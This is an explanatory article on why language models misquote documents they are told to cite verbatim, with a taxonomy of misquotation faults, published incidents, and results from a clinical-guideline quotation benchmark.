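# Why language models misquote the sources they are told to cite, even at low temperature

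## What happens when a language model is told to quote its source?

A large language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, and many people use them to ask questions about documents such as leases, clinical guidelines and annual reports. Because the answer can be wrong, careful users also ask the assistant to quote, word for word, the passage it relied on. The reply usually includes text in quotation marks that sounds like the document, but sometimes the document doesn't contain those words.

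A verbatim quotation presents words as the source's own and exactly reproduces one continuous stretch of the source, called a span. A citation is a marker that links a statement to a place in a source, whether or not the statement uses the source's words.

Take an invented lease that contains this sentence:

> "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before leaving, except where the building is unsafe."

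A user pastes the lease into a chat assistant and types, "How much notice does the tenant have to give? Answer the question, and quote verbatim the sentence you relied on." A correct quotation reproduces the lease's twenty-word sentence exactly, including the exception. An assistant can answer correctly but misquote the sentence, and someone who sees only the reply can't tell.

### Why readers ask for the words

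Researchers ask models to quote their sources mostly to save readers time. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen models on questions about heart and diabetes guidelines, with busy clinicians in mind. A citation to a web page, a whole paper or a guideline section leaves the clinician to find the relevant line, and many readers take the mere presence of a citation as proof. A quote beside the claim lets the reader check it without opening the document. At DeepMind, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) had already chosen quotes over links in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, because people could then judge the support for a claim faster.

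*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) had people evaluate seven systems, ranging from search-engine snippets, through answers assembled from quotations, to free rewriting. As answers moved away from the sources' own words, checking the cited information took up to three times as long. A reader checking an exact quote only has to make sure it hasn't been taken out of context, but a reader checking a reworded passage also has to decide whether the rewording is faithful. People did find the rewritten answers more useful, by as much as 200%, so asking for a free answer with a quotation beside it is an attempt to get both benefits.

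However, a quotation spares the reader from checking the source only if it is exact. Worledge and colleagues used string matching (a search for identical text) to tie each quotation to its source. A reader who has to make that comparison by hand still has to open the document.

Some people ask for quotations to improve the answer itself. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for users of its Claude models, recommends extracting word-for-word quotes from a long document before starting the task, to keep the work tied to the text. It also suggests having the model look for a quote to support each claim in its draft and delete any claim that has none. This too works only if the quotes are real, since a model could otherwise keep an unsupported claim by writing a plausible quote for it.

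### From naming a document to reproducing its words

A user can ask an assistant to cite its source with varying precision. The loosest request is for the name of the document ("according to the lease"). Stricter requests are for the section ("clause 14"), the exact sentence ("clause 14, second sentence"), or a word-for-word quotation.

Most research studies citing whole documents or paragraphs rather than quoting exact words. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, reviewed 134 papers on systems that back their text with evidence. The unit of evidence was a whole document in 43% of the studies, a paragraph in 40%, a single sentence in 12%, and a piece as small as a word or word part in 2%. Only 13% of the papers aimed at quoting, while 75% aimed at citing (a paper could do both).

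A citation can point to a sentence without reproducing it. "Clause 14 requires thirty days' notice unless the building is unsafe" is a good citation, though it changes the lease's "except where" to "unless" and omits "written" and "at least". Worledge and colleagues allow for such answers by defining a paraphrase, which must convey the same information as the source, and a looser "entailed" answer, which may drop information but not add any. A verbatim quotation must match the source's wording, so changing the lease's "shall" to "must" makes the quotation wrong even if the tenant's duty is unchanged. Anyone can check a quotation mechanically by searching the lease for the string, whereas judging a paraphrase takes a reader who understands both texts.

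Zhang and colleagues wrote a strict prompt for their test. It asks for two or three short sentences of plain prose. After each clinical claim, the model must add a marker containing the identifier of a guideline section and a short passage copied verbatim from that section. If the sections contain no answer, the model must say so rather than fall back on general knowledge. The prompt also gives examples of good and bad markers. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that "an instruction is not a guarantee", so they still checked every quotation with software.

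### Supplied text and remembered text

The lease is in the prompt, so the model has the exact wording to quote from. When a user asks for the opening of a famous speech without supplying the text, the result looks much the same on the screen, but the model has to produce it from its parameters, the numbers set by training. The exact wording may never have been recoverable from those numbers. Schreieder and colleagues call this the parametric approach and found 25 cases of it in the literature, against 126 that bring in outside sources.

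Often a search program finds relevant passages in outside sources and inserts them into the prompt before the model starts its answer. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In other cases, the user pastes in the document. Either way, the exact words are available for the model to quote as it writes.

Misquoting supplied text is stranger than misquoting from memory, and much easier to prove, because the correct words are in the prompt. It also needs a different explanation, since a gap in what the model learned cannot account for the error.

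### How the lease and the instruction reach the model

A language model receives the document, the question and the instruction to quote as one sequence, though they look separate on the screen. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, describes the steps. Software first assembles the prompt, starting with a system prompt that sets the assistant's task and tone and that the user normally never sees. Claude's system prompt runs to thousands of tokens. The software then adds any earlier turns of the conversation and the user's new message.

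Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* advises wrapping each source document in labelled tags, with the file name in its own tag, and its example puts the request after the documents. The tags show where the lease starts and stops, but they are text like the rest of the prompt and do not store a separate copy of the lease that the model could later retrieve intact.

The software next cuts the whole sequence into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, often with the preceding space attached, but Jurafsky and Martin show a German title of 12 words that comes to 27 tokens. Each token has an index number, which the software replaces with an embedding, a list of numbers that the model's neural network can process. The network therefore receives the tenant sentence as a couple of dozen embeddings in the middle of thousands.

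The instruction to quote verbatim is also part of the context from which the model predicts what comes next. It doesn't trigger a copy operation, as a "copy" command would in a conventional program. Models follow instructions only because of further training on examples of instructions and good responses. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from before that training was standard, in which an early GPT model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French and replied in English that the small dog had crossed the road. Current models are much better at following instructions, but the instruction to quote still works by making some continuations more probable than others.

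### One token at a time

The network outputs a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard calculation turns these scores into probabilities. The program picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the network again on the longer sequence. It repeats this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response. Many current models write out some reasoning before the answer, using the same loop.

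The picking step is where temperature comes in. Temperature is a setting that controls how strongly the choice favours high-scoring tokens (it divides the logits before they become probabilities). Jurafsky and Martin illustrate it with the phrase "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The chance of each word coming next, rounded, is:

| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.1 |
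|---|---|---|---|
| all | 44% | 59% | 95% |
| the | 33% | 32% | 5% |
| your | 15% | 7% | 0% |
| that | 8% | 2% | 0% |

At temperature 1 the program draws from the model's probabilities as they stand, and "the" comes up a third of the time. At 0.1 it almost always writes "all". A temperature of 0 stands for greedy decoding, which always takes the highest-scoring token. This involves no chance, so the same model with the same context and the same probabilities produces the same string every time. Jurafsky and Martin add that greedy decoding tends to produce generic and repetitive prose, which is why ordinary chat seldom uses it. Lowering the temperature reduces variety, which is no loss to someone who wants exact quotations, but it acts only on the model's own scores. It doesn't change the order of the words in the table, and nothing in the calculation refers to the lease.

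### The quotation is new text

Suppose the assistant has written that the tenant has to give thirty days' notice, then an opening quotation mark, then "The tenant". The network now scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. "Shall" ought to score very high, since the lease is in the context and the user has asked for its wording, but "must" and "has" get scores too. The program picks one and repeats the process for the next word. To quote the tenant sentence perfectly, it has to pick about twenty words in a row that match the lease, plus the comma and the full stop. If it picks a wrong word, that word joins the context, and the model predicts the rest of the sentence from text that includes the error.

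The model generates a quotation with the same procedure that produced the sentence before it. No program opens the lease, finds the sentence and pastes it into the answer. The quotation marks are tokens too, and they don't switch the software into a copying mode or guarantee that the text between them is accurate. When the quotation matches the lease, as it usually does with a good current model, it is because the model selected the lease's next word at every step.

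GopherCite, a 2022 system built by Menick and colleagues, wrote its claim, the title of the source document and the supporting quote as a single string, separated by special symbols. Because the claim came first, the probability of the quote depended on that claim as well as on the source. After a short round of training on examples that human raters had approved, the largest version, with 280 billion parameters, quoted verbatim about 75% of the time on material it had not trained on. For the finished system, the team added software that restricted the model to exact quotes while it was quoting. Without this software, the model failed on about a quarter of its attempts, even though it had the source in its context and had been trained specifically to quote. The 75% figure does not indicate how accurately current models quote.

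A language model told to quote its source generates the quote as it does any other text. Anthropic's *Citations*, which documents a feature of its programming interface, notes that customers who ask Claude to write out direct quotes pay for them as output tokens. The feature avoids that charge because ordinary software extracts the cited passage from the document. In *Deterministic Quoting*, mattyyeung proposes that a database lookup supply the quotes after the model has finished, because source text that passes through the model can change on the way to the user.

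Readers expect quotation marks to enclose a source's exact words. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reported that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article in February 2026 that quoted sentences from a blog post by Scott Shambaugh that do not appear in the post. The reporter, Benj Edwards, gave his account in Aftermath's *Story About AI Being Mean Gets Pulled*. He had tried to extract verbatim passages with a different AI tool, which refused to process the post. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words, which he failed to notice because he was ill and in a hurry. The account does not describe ChatGPT failing to follow an instruction to quote verbatim, so it is weak evidence of how often such instructions fail, but better evidence of how easily people mistake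 a paraphrase for the original once it is copied out of a chat. In another case, described in a New York Times correction that Willison (2026) reproduces, an AI tool presented its own summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation, and the paper attributed the remark to him.

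## In what ways do the quotations depart from the source or from the instruction?

A reply can contain wording errors, where the text inside the quotation marks differs from the source, or compliance errors, where the assistant ignores instructions about where and how to quote. Either can occur without the other. An assistant can copy a clause from a lease exactly but name the wrong clause, or follow every formatting rule but replace "shall" with "must".

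### Nine ways to misquote one sentence

The table gives an example of each fault of wording, using the tenant sentence: "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before leaving, except where the building is unsafe." The examples of the splice and the overrun also use a hypothetical next sentence from the lease: "The landlord shall return the deposit within fourteen days of the tenant leaving."

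| Fault | What the assistant puts in quotation marks | What changes for the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Changed punctuation or spelling | "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice at least 30 days before leaving except where the building is unsafe." | Nothing |
| Silent correction | The tenant sentence with "written", although this copy of the lease has the misprint "writen" | Nothing |
| Swapped word | "The tenant must give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before leaving, except where the building is unsafe." | Nothing |
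| Paraphrase | "Tenants have to tell the landlord a month before they move out, unless the building isn't safe." | Notice no longer has to be in writing, and a month replaces thirty days |
| Truncation | "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice at least thirty days before leaving." | The exception is gone |
| Silent elision | "The tenant shall give the landlord notice at least thirty days before leaving, except where the building is unsafe." | A phone call seems to be enough |
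| Splicing | "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice within fourteen days of the tenant leaving." | Notice can come after the move |
| Overrun | The tenant sentence, followed by the sentence about the deposit | Nothing |
| Invention | "The tenant may leave without notice if the rent is paid in full." | A right that the lease doesn't grant |

One quotation can have several of these faults at once. A reader who sees only the reply will miss most of them, because nearly every version in the table sounds like a lease. A reader who has the lease can search it for the quoted words. The search will fail for seven of the nine faults, but it will succeed for truncation (if the reader leaves off the final full stop) and overrun, because those words appear together in the lease. A failed search gives little indication of how serious the fault is, since a missing comma will make it fail just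 as an invented sentence will.

### Small edits

Writing "30" for "thirty", or dropping the comma before "except", doesn't change the tenant's duty, and few readers would notice or mind. But punctuation matters in some documents, such as those where a comma determines how much of a list an exception covers.

Silent correction means fixing the source's mistakes, or modernising its spelling, without telling the reader. Correcting "writen" does no harm. But if a lease's typist put "thirty days after leaving" where the landlord meant "before", a lawyer reviewing the lease needs to see that mistake, and a corrected quotation hides it. In an old letter, odd spelling can help a historian date the text or identify the writer. In an interview transcript, a false start or a wrong word may be what the reader is looking for. The reader of the reply gets no warning, since the corrected version looks more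 like a proper quotation than the original does.

There is something close to a recorded case of silent correction in *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effect on truth. It came out in May 2026, and Rosenbaum, who wrote it, later found 26 quotations in it that didn't hold up. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) writes that AI "fixed" some of the quotes during editing. If so, the model had the manuscript's version of those quotes, though not necessarily the original source. This is weak evidence of silent correction, because "fixed" could mean anything from correcting a slip to rewriting a sentence, and Rosenbaum is reconstructing the process months later.

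Harmless and serious word swaps look alike. Replacing "shall" with "must" leaves the tenant's duty unchanged, but "should" would make it advice and "may" would make it a choice. Zhang and colleagues found a related error in the models' own sentences, which they call strength inflation, in which a doctor "should" do something according to the guideline but "must" according to the model's claim. They also describe scope inflation, in which advice for diabetic patients becomes advice for all patients. A careful reader can catch both errors by comparing the claim with the exact quote beside it. But if the swap is inside the quotation marks, the quote can agree with the claim while both differ from the source, and then the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

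### Paraphrase inside quotation marks

The chatty tone of "Tenants have to tell the landlord" might make a reader doubt a quotation from a lease, but not one from a blog post, because bloggers write that way. 404 Media reproduced one of the sentences that Ars Technica had wrongly attributed to Scott Shambaugh's blog, a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". A programmer could plausibly write that after an AI agent had attacked him online, which helps explain how it was published.

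The model probably had the source in this case, though the only evidence is a statement by the reporter, Benj Edwards, that he had pasted the post into ChatGPT. Edwards said in the same statement, which Aftermath reprinted, that the tool he tried first had failed because of a content policy, but Techdirt points to the blog's protection against AI crawlers.

Edwards called the result a paraphrase. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) called the quotations fabricated. Both labels can be fair, because an inaccurate quotation is a paraphrase only if the source contains the thought, and a reader has to know the source to judge that. The difference may not matter much to the person misquoted. Shambaugh complained that he had never written the words.

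### Words left out, joined or added

A truncated quotation stops before the end of the relevant passage. If a quotation from a lease leaves out "except where the building is unsafe", a tenant could stay in a dangerous building for a month. The shortened sentence doesn't look wrong, because it is grammatical and a search of the lease will find it word for word.

Whether a short quotation counts as truncated depends on the request. A user who asks for "the sentence you relied on" should get the whole sentence. Zhang and colleagues asked for a short passage, so a fragment was a correct response to their prompt, but it can still leave out something the reader needs. One of their recorded answers advises telling a pregnant patient about taking low-dose aspirin daily from 12 weeks' gestation. The passage it quotes covers the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but doesn't mention 12 weeks. Even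 if every quoted word is accurate, the reader can't use the quotation to confirm when treatment should start.

Silent elision removes words from the middle of a quotation without marking the gap. A model can easily drop "written" from a lease's requirement of "written notice", and a reader could then wrongly conclude that a tenant who phoned the landlord has given proper notice. The change is harder to spot than a truncation because the quotation starts and ends where the lease's sentence does. An exact search for the whole quotation would expose the error, but most people in a hurry would search only for the opening words, which would take them to the right sentence and seem to confirm the quotation.

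A splice joins words from separate passages as if they were continuous. In the table, both halves come straight from the lease, but together they impose a deadline that the lease does not contain. Someone who recognises either half may be more inclined to trust the whole. *The Future of Truth* contained a similar fault. According to the Miami Herald's *Book on Truth in the Age of AI Contains Quotes Made Up*, a syndicated New York Times report, the book quoted the philosopher Lee McIntyre in two fragments within one sentence. McIntyre confirmed the first fragment but said he had not used the wording of the second. This was not a true splice, because only one fragment was genuine, but that fragment made the false one more credible.

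Overrun, in which the assistant keeps copying past the end of the requested span, is the mildest of these faults. It is also the easiest to notice, because the quotation is too long. It can still mislead in a transcript, where the next line may belong to another speaker and be attributed to the wrong person.

### What an editor may change

Ordinary editorial practice allows some changes to a quotation. A writer may leave words out and mark the gap with an ellipsis, add an explanatory word in square brackets, or change the case of the first letter to fit the surrounding sentence. Legal writing usually puts the changed letter in brackets too. Some publishers let an editor silently fix an obvious misprint in a modern source, but editors of historical documents generally keep the old spelling, or print "[sic]" after an error to show that it is in the source. Most of these rules are meant to let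 the reader see where the text has changed.

Zhang and colleagues made similar allowances when they checked quotations with software. They ignored differences in capitalization, spacing, and the style of quotation marks and dashes. They also accepted an ellipsis if the pieces on either side appeared in the cited section in the same order.

A quotation can mislead even when an ellipsis marks the gap. Take this version of the tenant sentence: "The tenant shall give the landlord written notice … where the building is unsafe." The ellipsis is in the right place and both pieces are exact, so the quotation would pass that check. But the missing words include "except", so the sentence now requires notice in the case the lease exempts. Editors have a rule against omissions that change the meaning, but applying it requires understanding the sentence. The reader can at least see from the ellipsis that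 there is something to look up.

### Invention in print and in court

An invented quotation has no counterpart in the source. The Miami Herald report gives several examples from Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*. The book credited the technology journalist Kara Swisher with a passage comparing a language model to a mirror, but Swisher said she "never said that". It also attributed two quotations to a book by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who said they weren't in her book and were also wrong. Rosenbaum told the paper that he had used ChatGPT and Claude for research, writing and editing. His account doesn't establish whether either tool had Swisher's or Barrett's text to copy from.

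Courts have recorded many such cases, because opposing lawyers look up each other's quotations. In *An v. Archblock*, the Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) examined a motion that attributed the line "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery" to an earlier judgment. (Discovery is the stage at which the parties exchange evidence.) That judgment was about a request for an arrest warrant, and the judge could not find the line in any other case, in Delaware or elsewhere. The line is short and sounds like something a court would have said at some point.

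Filings by professional lawyers have had the same problem:

- In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the court found that a federal prosecutor, Rudy Renfer, had knowingly submitted a brief containing fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. He had drafted it with generative AI without verifying the contents, and the court reprimanded him publicly.
- In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeal, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) dealt with a brief whose quotations and citations the underlying cases did not support. Texas Lawbook gives the court's count as 16 instances of fabricated quotations and 5 other serious misrepresentations.
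- In a patent case, Judge Julie Robinson listed nonexistent quotations separately from incorrect citations and from misrepresentations, as Bloomberg Government's *Judge Slams Patent Lawyers for AI-Hallucinated Cites in Brief* (2025) reported.

In another Delaware case, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, lawyers used a generative AI tool to revise the text of a brief. Will (2026) describes fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions in the brief. The day after the other side pointed them out, the lawyers filed a corrected version in which they had deleted the quotation marks but kept the false statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a judgment for an idea it doesn't contain, that the financial interests of fiduciaries (people who manage something on another's behalf) almost always align with those of the entities they serve.

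Deleting the quotation marks fixed the wording error in a narrow sense, since the sentence was no longer presented as a judge's exact words. But it was still just as false, and it was harder to check because readers could no longer disprove it with a simple search.

Will's order directed the lawyer who signed the brief to explain how and when he had used AI, but it does not establish whether the tool had access to the text of the judgments when it produced the quotations. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) identifies the tool as Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search product, and reports that the lawyer used it to help draft and condense arguments. The tool might have retrieved the judgments themselves or only pages about them.

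The same doubt applies to the other filings. A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for its quotations wherever they came from, so a court can punish the failure to check them without finding out what text the model had. The court cases are good evidence that professionals miss misquotations, but they can't establish that a model misquoted a document it had been given. The Ars Technica episode is a better example of that.

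### Why a small change can be worse than an obvious one

The harm a misquotation does depends on how much it changes the meaning and whether anyone catches it. A missing comma usually goes unnoticed and does no harm. The invented right to leave without notice would matter a great deal, but a tenant who doubts it can search the lease and find that it isn't there. The truncated sentence is harder to catch, because a tenant who checks will find it word for word in the lease and may not read on to the exception.

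Rosenbaum says he caught dead links, false reference numbers and quotes without a source, which he found "easy to spot", but some of the errors that read cleanly survived five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. McIntyre, who was himself misquoted, told the Times that the ideas in the quotes it had flagged were in keeping with his work, but that the phrase "societal value" looked off. A reader who knows his work less well is unlikely to notice anything wrong.

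This argument has a limit, since plenty of completely invented quotations have also reached print and the courts. An invented quotation is easy to expose only if somebody looks it up, and in these cases the writers hadn't. But a reader who checks quickly is much more likely to catch an invented sentence than a missing "written" or "except". In a lease or a clinical guideline, single words like these often determine what someone should do.

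### When the assistant doesn't follow the instruction

Compliance faults leave the source's wording unchanged but damage the link between the quotation and the claim. Zhang and colleagues reproduce three examples, all from small models that had the guideline sections in the prompt and were told to put a quotation after every clinical claim.

Z.ai's GLM-4.7-Flash gave no citation. It answered only that the guideline recommends a blood pressure target below 130/80 for adults with hypertension and chronic kidney disease. In the lease example, the equivalent would be answering only "The tenant has to give thirty days' notice." The answer may well be right, and this is probably the least deceptive fault in the classification because the reader can see at once that the quotation is missing.

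Claude Haiku 4.5, answering a question about a 50-year-old man with the same two conditions, cited the target correctly. It then added a closing sentence without a citation, calling the target a Class I recommendation and describing the evidence as strong for one blood pressure reading and as expert opinion for the other. A clinician would use these checkable claims to decide how much weight to give the advice, and could easily assume that the preceding citation covers them too. In the lease example, the assistant might quote the tenant sentence exactly and then add, "A tenant who gives late notice therefore loses the deposit."

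GPT-4.1 mini put every citation at the end. Its answer about a 45-year-old woman with obesity and diabetes covered diet, exercise, weight loss, statins, cholesterol targets and referral to a dietitian, then gave five citations in a row. The reader has to work out which quotation belongs to which claim, and may not notice that one claim has none.

Zhang and colleagues separated misplaced citations from missing ones by changing how they counted. They normally credited a citation only to the nearest claim before it, which meant GPT-4.1 mini had citations for 49.6% of its claims. When they credited each citation to as many as five preceding claims, the figure rose to 86.3%, so most of the claims first counted as uncited had a misplaced citation. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 74.8% to 78.8%, so most of its uncited claims had no citation nearby.

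An assistant can also name the wrong section. If it quotes the tenant sentence exactly but labels it clause 9 instead of clause 14, the meaning is intact and the reply looks correct, but a reader who checks clause 9 won't find the sentence and may conclude that the assistant made it up. Zhang and colleagues failed any quotation that did not appear in the section cited for it, even if the words appeared elsewhere in the guideline. *The Future of Truth* contained a similar error. It attributed a genuine quote from Meredith Broussard, a New York University professor, to her book *Artificial Unintelligence*, but she had said it in a 2023 radio interview, according to the Miami Herald. Broussard could not tell whether AI or a person had misattributed it.

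The citation's format matters because software often has to read the citation before a person does. Zhang and colleagues specified a marker with two curly braces on each side and a vertical bar between the section's identifier and the quote. They intended an interface to turn each marker into a small number linked to its quotation. If the model writes single braces, a program built for double braces may not recognise the marker, and the reader may see raw code or lose the link to the quotation.

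The instructions also required each claim to be a complete sentence without its marker. Claude Haiku 4.5 often made the quoted evidence part of the sentence, so little was left once the software removed the markers. Partly for this reason, only 345 of its 792 sentences counted as claims, compared with 657 of 672 for Claude Sonnet 5. In an answer about a lease, for example, the model might write "The tenant must" and put the rest of the sentence inside the marker. The reader would then see only those three words and a small number.

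## How often do current models fail?

The failure rate depends heavily on the model. When Zhang and colleagues tested fourteen models on clinical guidelines, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash copied every quotation correctly, but GPT-4.1 mini got about a third of its quotations wrong. Even the best models' quotations, though accurate, often proved only part of the claim beside them.

### How the guideline test worked

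The test used four guidelines from the American Heart Association and the American Diabetes Association, on high blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write three questions about each of 74 subsections, 222 in total. For each subsection, one question asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the options with a patient. Two clinicians had reviewed an earlier set of 135 questions made with the same prompts. One approved all of them, and the other suggested wording changes to five.

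For each question, another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, chose the relevant guideline sections, about four on average. It did this once per question, and all fourteen models received the same sections, so none had an advantage in what it could read. In separate trials of this step, the selection included the section the question was based on about 92% of the time.

The models ran at their default temperature, and all but one reasoned before answering, so the results reflect ordinary use and can't show what a low temperature would have changed. The conditions were otherwise favourable, because the guidelines contained an answer to every question and the detailed prompt asked for only a short reply. Zhang and colleagues call this close to a best case and warn that models could do worse when the documents don't contain the evidence.

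They checked the answers in stages. Software removed the citation markers and split the text into sentences, and a language model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim. The next three measurements were:

- Citation coverage is the share of claims that have a citation.
- Verbatim compliance is the share of citations whose quotation appears in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting.
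- Support is whether the quoted words are enough to establish the claim. A second language model, the judge, saw only the question, the claim and its accurate quotations, and rated the claim as fully supported, partly supported, unsupported or contradicted.

These percentages don't all measure the same thing. Suppose an assistant makes ten claims about a lease and attaches one quotation each to eight of them. Its citation coverage is 80%. If six of the eight quotations match the lease, its verbatim compliance is 75%, because this is a percentage of quotations rather than claims. If only three of those six fully support the claims they're attached to, the assistant has fully supported 30% of its claims.

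The table gives the results for eight of the fourteen models.

| Model | Claims with a citation | Quotations that match the source | Claims that their quotations fully support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 66.2% | 13.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 69.0% | 24.9% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 66.1% | 78.8% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 97.4% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% |
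| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 99.1% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 100.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% |

### Quotations that don't match

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-4.7-Flash were the only models with verbatim compliance below 94%. All three are small, cheap models, but small size doesn't fully explain their scores, since GPT-5 mini's quotations matched the source 99.1% of the time. A lack of reasoning doesn't fully explain them either. GPT-4.1 mini was the only model that didn't reason before answering, but Claude Haiku 4.5 had a budget of more than 16,000 reasoning tokens and still got 31% of its quotations wrong.

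Some of these scores depend heavily on the matching rule. 44.8% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations matched the guideline character for character, and another 23.9% passed because they differed only in formatting. If the rule had required exact matches, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have failed on more than half of its quotations. Claude Opus 5's score would hardly have changed, because 99.5% of its quotations were identical to the source.

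An accurate quotation with the wrong section label also counted as a failure, so some failures may not be misquotations. The published totals don't separate labeling errors from misquotations.

Claude Opus 5's perfect score covers 1,065 quotations and Gemini 3.8 Flash's covers 682, but both models could still misquote occasionally. By a common statistical rule of thumb, a run of 1,065 independent successes is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test, Claude Opus 5 did make an error. In the third round, 98.6% of its claims had a citation and 98.5% had an accurate quotation, a difference of one claim.

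### Accurate quotations that prove too little

Claude Opus 5 put an accurate quotation beside 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. For Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, the figures were 97.9% and 33.1%.

Most of the shortfall came from what Zhang and colleagues call an unsupported addition, where the claim includes a point that the quotation doesn't mention. One of their examples is Claude Opus 5's aspirin answer, described earlier, because its quotation leaves out the 12-week starting point. In another, GLM-5.2 gave dose ranges for two statins and said that they can cut LDL cholesterol by at least 50%. The quotation recommends both drugs for high-risk patients but gives no doses or percentage.

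In 347 of Claude Opus 5's 401 shortfalls, the claim added something the quotation did not support. In 40 others the claim was stronger than the quotation, in nine it covered more patients, and in five it presented an association as a cause. Across all fourteen models, the judge found that only two of the 7,049 claims with an accurate quotation contradicted it.

Long sentences explain part of the problem, since a sentence that makes more points needs more evidence. More than half of the Claude Opus 5 claims that went to the judge had at least 35 words. The judge rated 28% of these as fully supported, compared with 59% of the claims under 25 words. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 72% and 81%. Because GPT-5.4 did better at every length, sentence length can't explain the whole gap between the two models.

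Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash both supplied roughly 1.2 characters of accurate quotation for every character of claim, but Gemini 3.8 Flash fully supported about twice as large a share of its claims. The amount of quoted text therefore doesn't explain the difference. The choice of passage seems to have mattered more than its length.

### Evidence the models had read but not quoted

A claim can go beyond its quotation and still come from the guideline. To measure how often this happened, Zhang and colleagues re-examined the partly supported claims that contained an unsupported addition. They gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the question, the claim and every section that the answering model had read, and asked it to copy text that supported the claim. Ordinary software then confirmed that the copied text was in the source.

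This step found the missing evidence for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 345 claims of this kind. Counting these with the claims that already had full support raises its share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rises from 75.6% to 92.7%. Most of the additions therefore seem to have come from the supplied text rather than being invented. But the software could confirm only that the recovered text was genuine, so these figures still depend on DeepSeek V4 Flash's rating of that text as sufficient.

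The recovery step helped the weakest models much less. GPT-4.1 mini reached 29.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 38.6%, largely because many of their claims had no accurate quotation in the first place.

If the model had supporting evidence but didn't quote it, the claim is more likely to be right, but a clinician still has to open the guideline to check it.

### How reliable the support figures are

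Because answers vary at the default temperature, Zhang and colleagues ran the whole test three times. The figures in the table come from the first run. The share of claims with an accurate quotation changed little between runs. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, scored 56.5%, 55.8% and 59.3%.

Full support varied more between rounds. Claude Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, and GPT-5.4 scored 75.6%, 81.3% and 78.5%. Ten of the fourteen models had their lowest score in the first round, so the headline figures are slightly low. Over the three rounds, Claude Opus 5 averaged 41.2% and GPT-5.4 averaged 78.4%, a gap much larger than the variation between rounds.

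DeepSeek V4 Flash produced the support ratings. Because a language model can misjudge evidence, two of the researchers rated 70 claim-quotation pairs by hand, without seeing the model's ratings. One agreed with the model on 91% of the pairs and the other on 89%, and the two researchers agreed with each other on 91%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance and has a maximum of 1, was between 0.81 and 0.86 for all three comparisons.

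When the judge and the researchers disagreed, the judge was usually stricter. Both researchers accepted all 30 pairs that the judge had rated fully supported, but they also rated as fully supported four or five of the 30 that it had rated partly supported. If the judge was equally strict with Claude Opus 5, the share of fully supported claims in the first round would be about 46% rather than 37%. This correction is rough because the sample is small and covers several models.

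Of the other judges, GPT-5 mini gave ratings close to DeepSeek V4 Flash's, but Grok 4.3 gave lower ones. Among claims with an accurate quotation, the share rated fully supported fell from 37.8% under the original judge to 29.6% under Grok 4.3 for Claude Opus 5, and from 76.9% to 64.1% for GPT-5.4. The exact percentages therefore depend on the judge, but the gap between the two models remains large.

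DeepSeek V4 Flash was also one of the fourteen models tested. Zhang and colleagues saw no sign that it favoured its own answers as a judge, but they couldn't rule out an effect from its earlier job of deciding which sentences counted as claims.

### A prompt that asks for complete evidence

The original prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", which may have encouraged the models to quote too little. Zhang and colleagues reran the test, changing only the request to ask for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes". The average quotation became 27% longer. Among claims with an accurate quotation, the share that were fully supported rose for every model, by an average of 11.3 percentage points.

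The share of all claims with complete evidence rose from 37.1% to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and from 75.6% to 88.2% for GPT-5.4 when one sentence in the prompt explicitly asked for it. The original results therefore partly reflect what the models were told to do. But even with that instruction, Claude Opus 5 left almost half of its claims without complete evidence.

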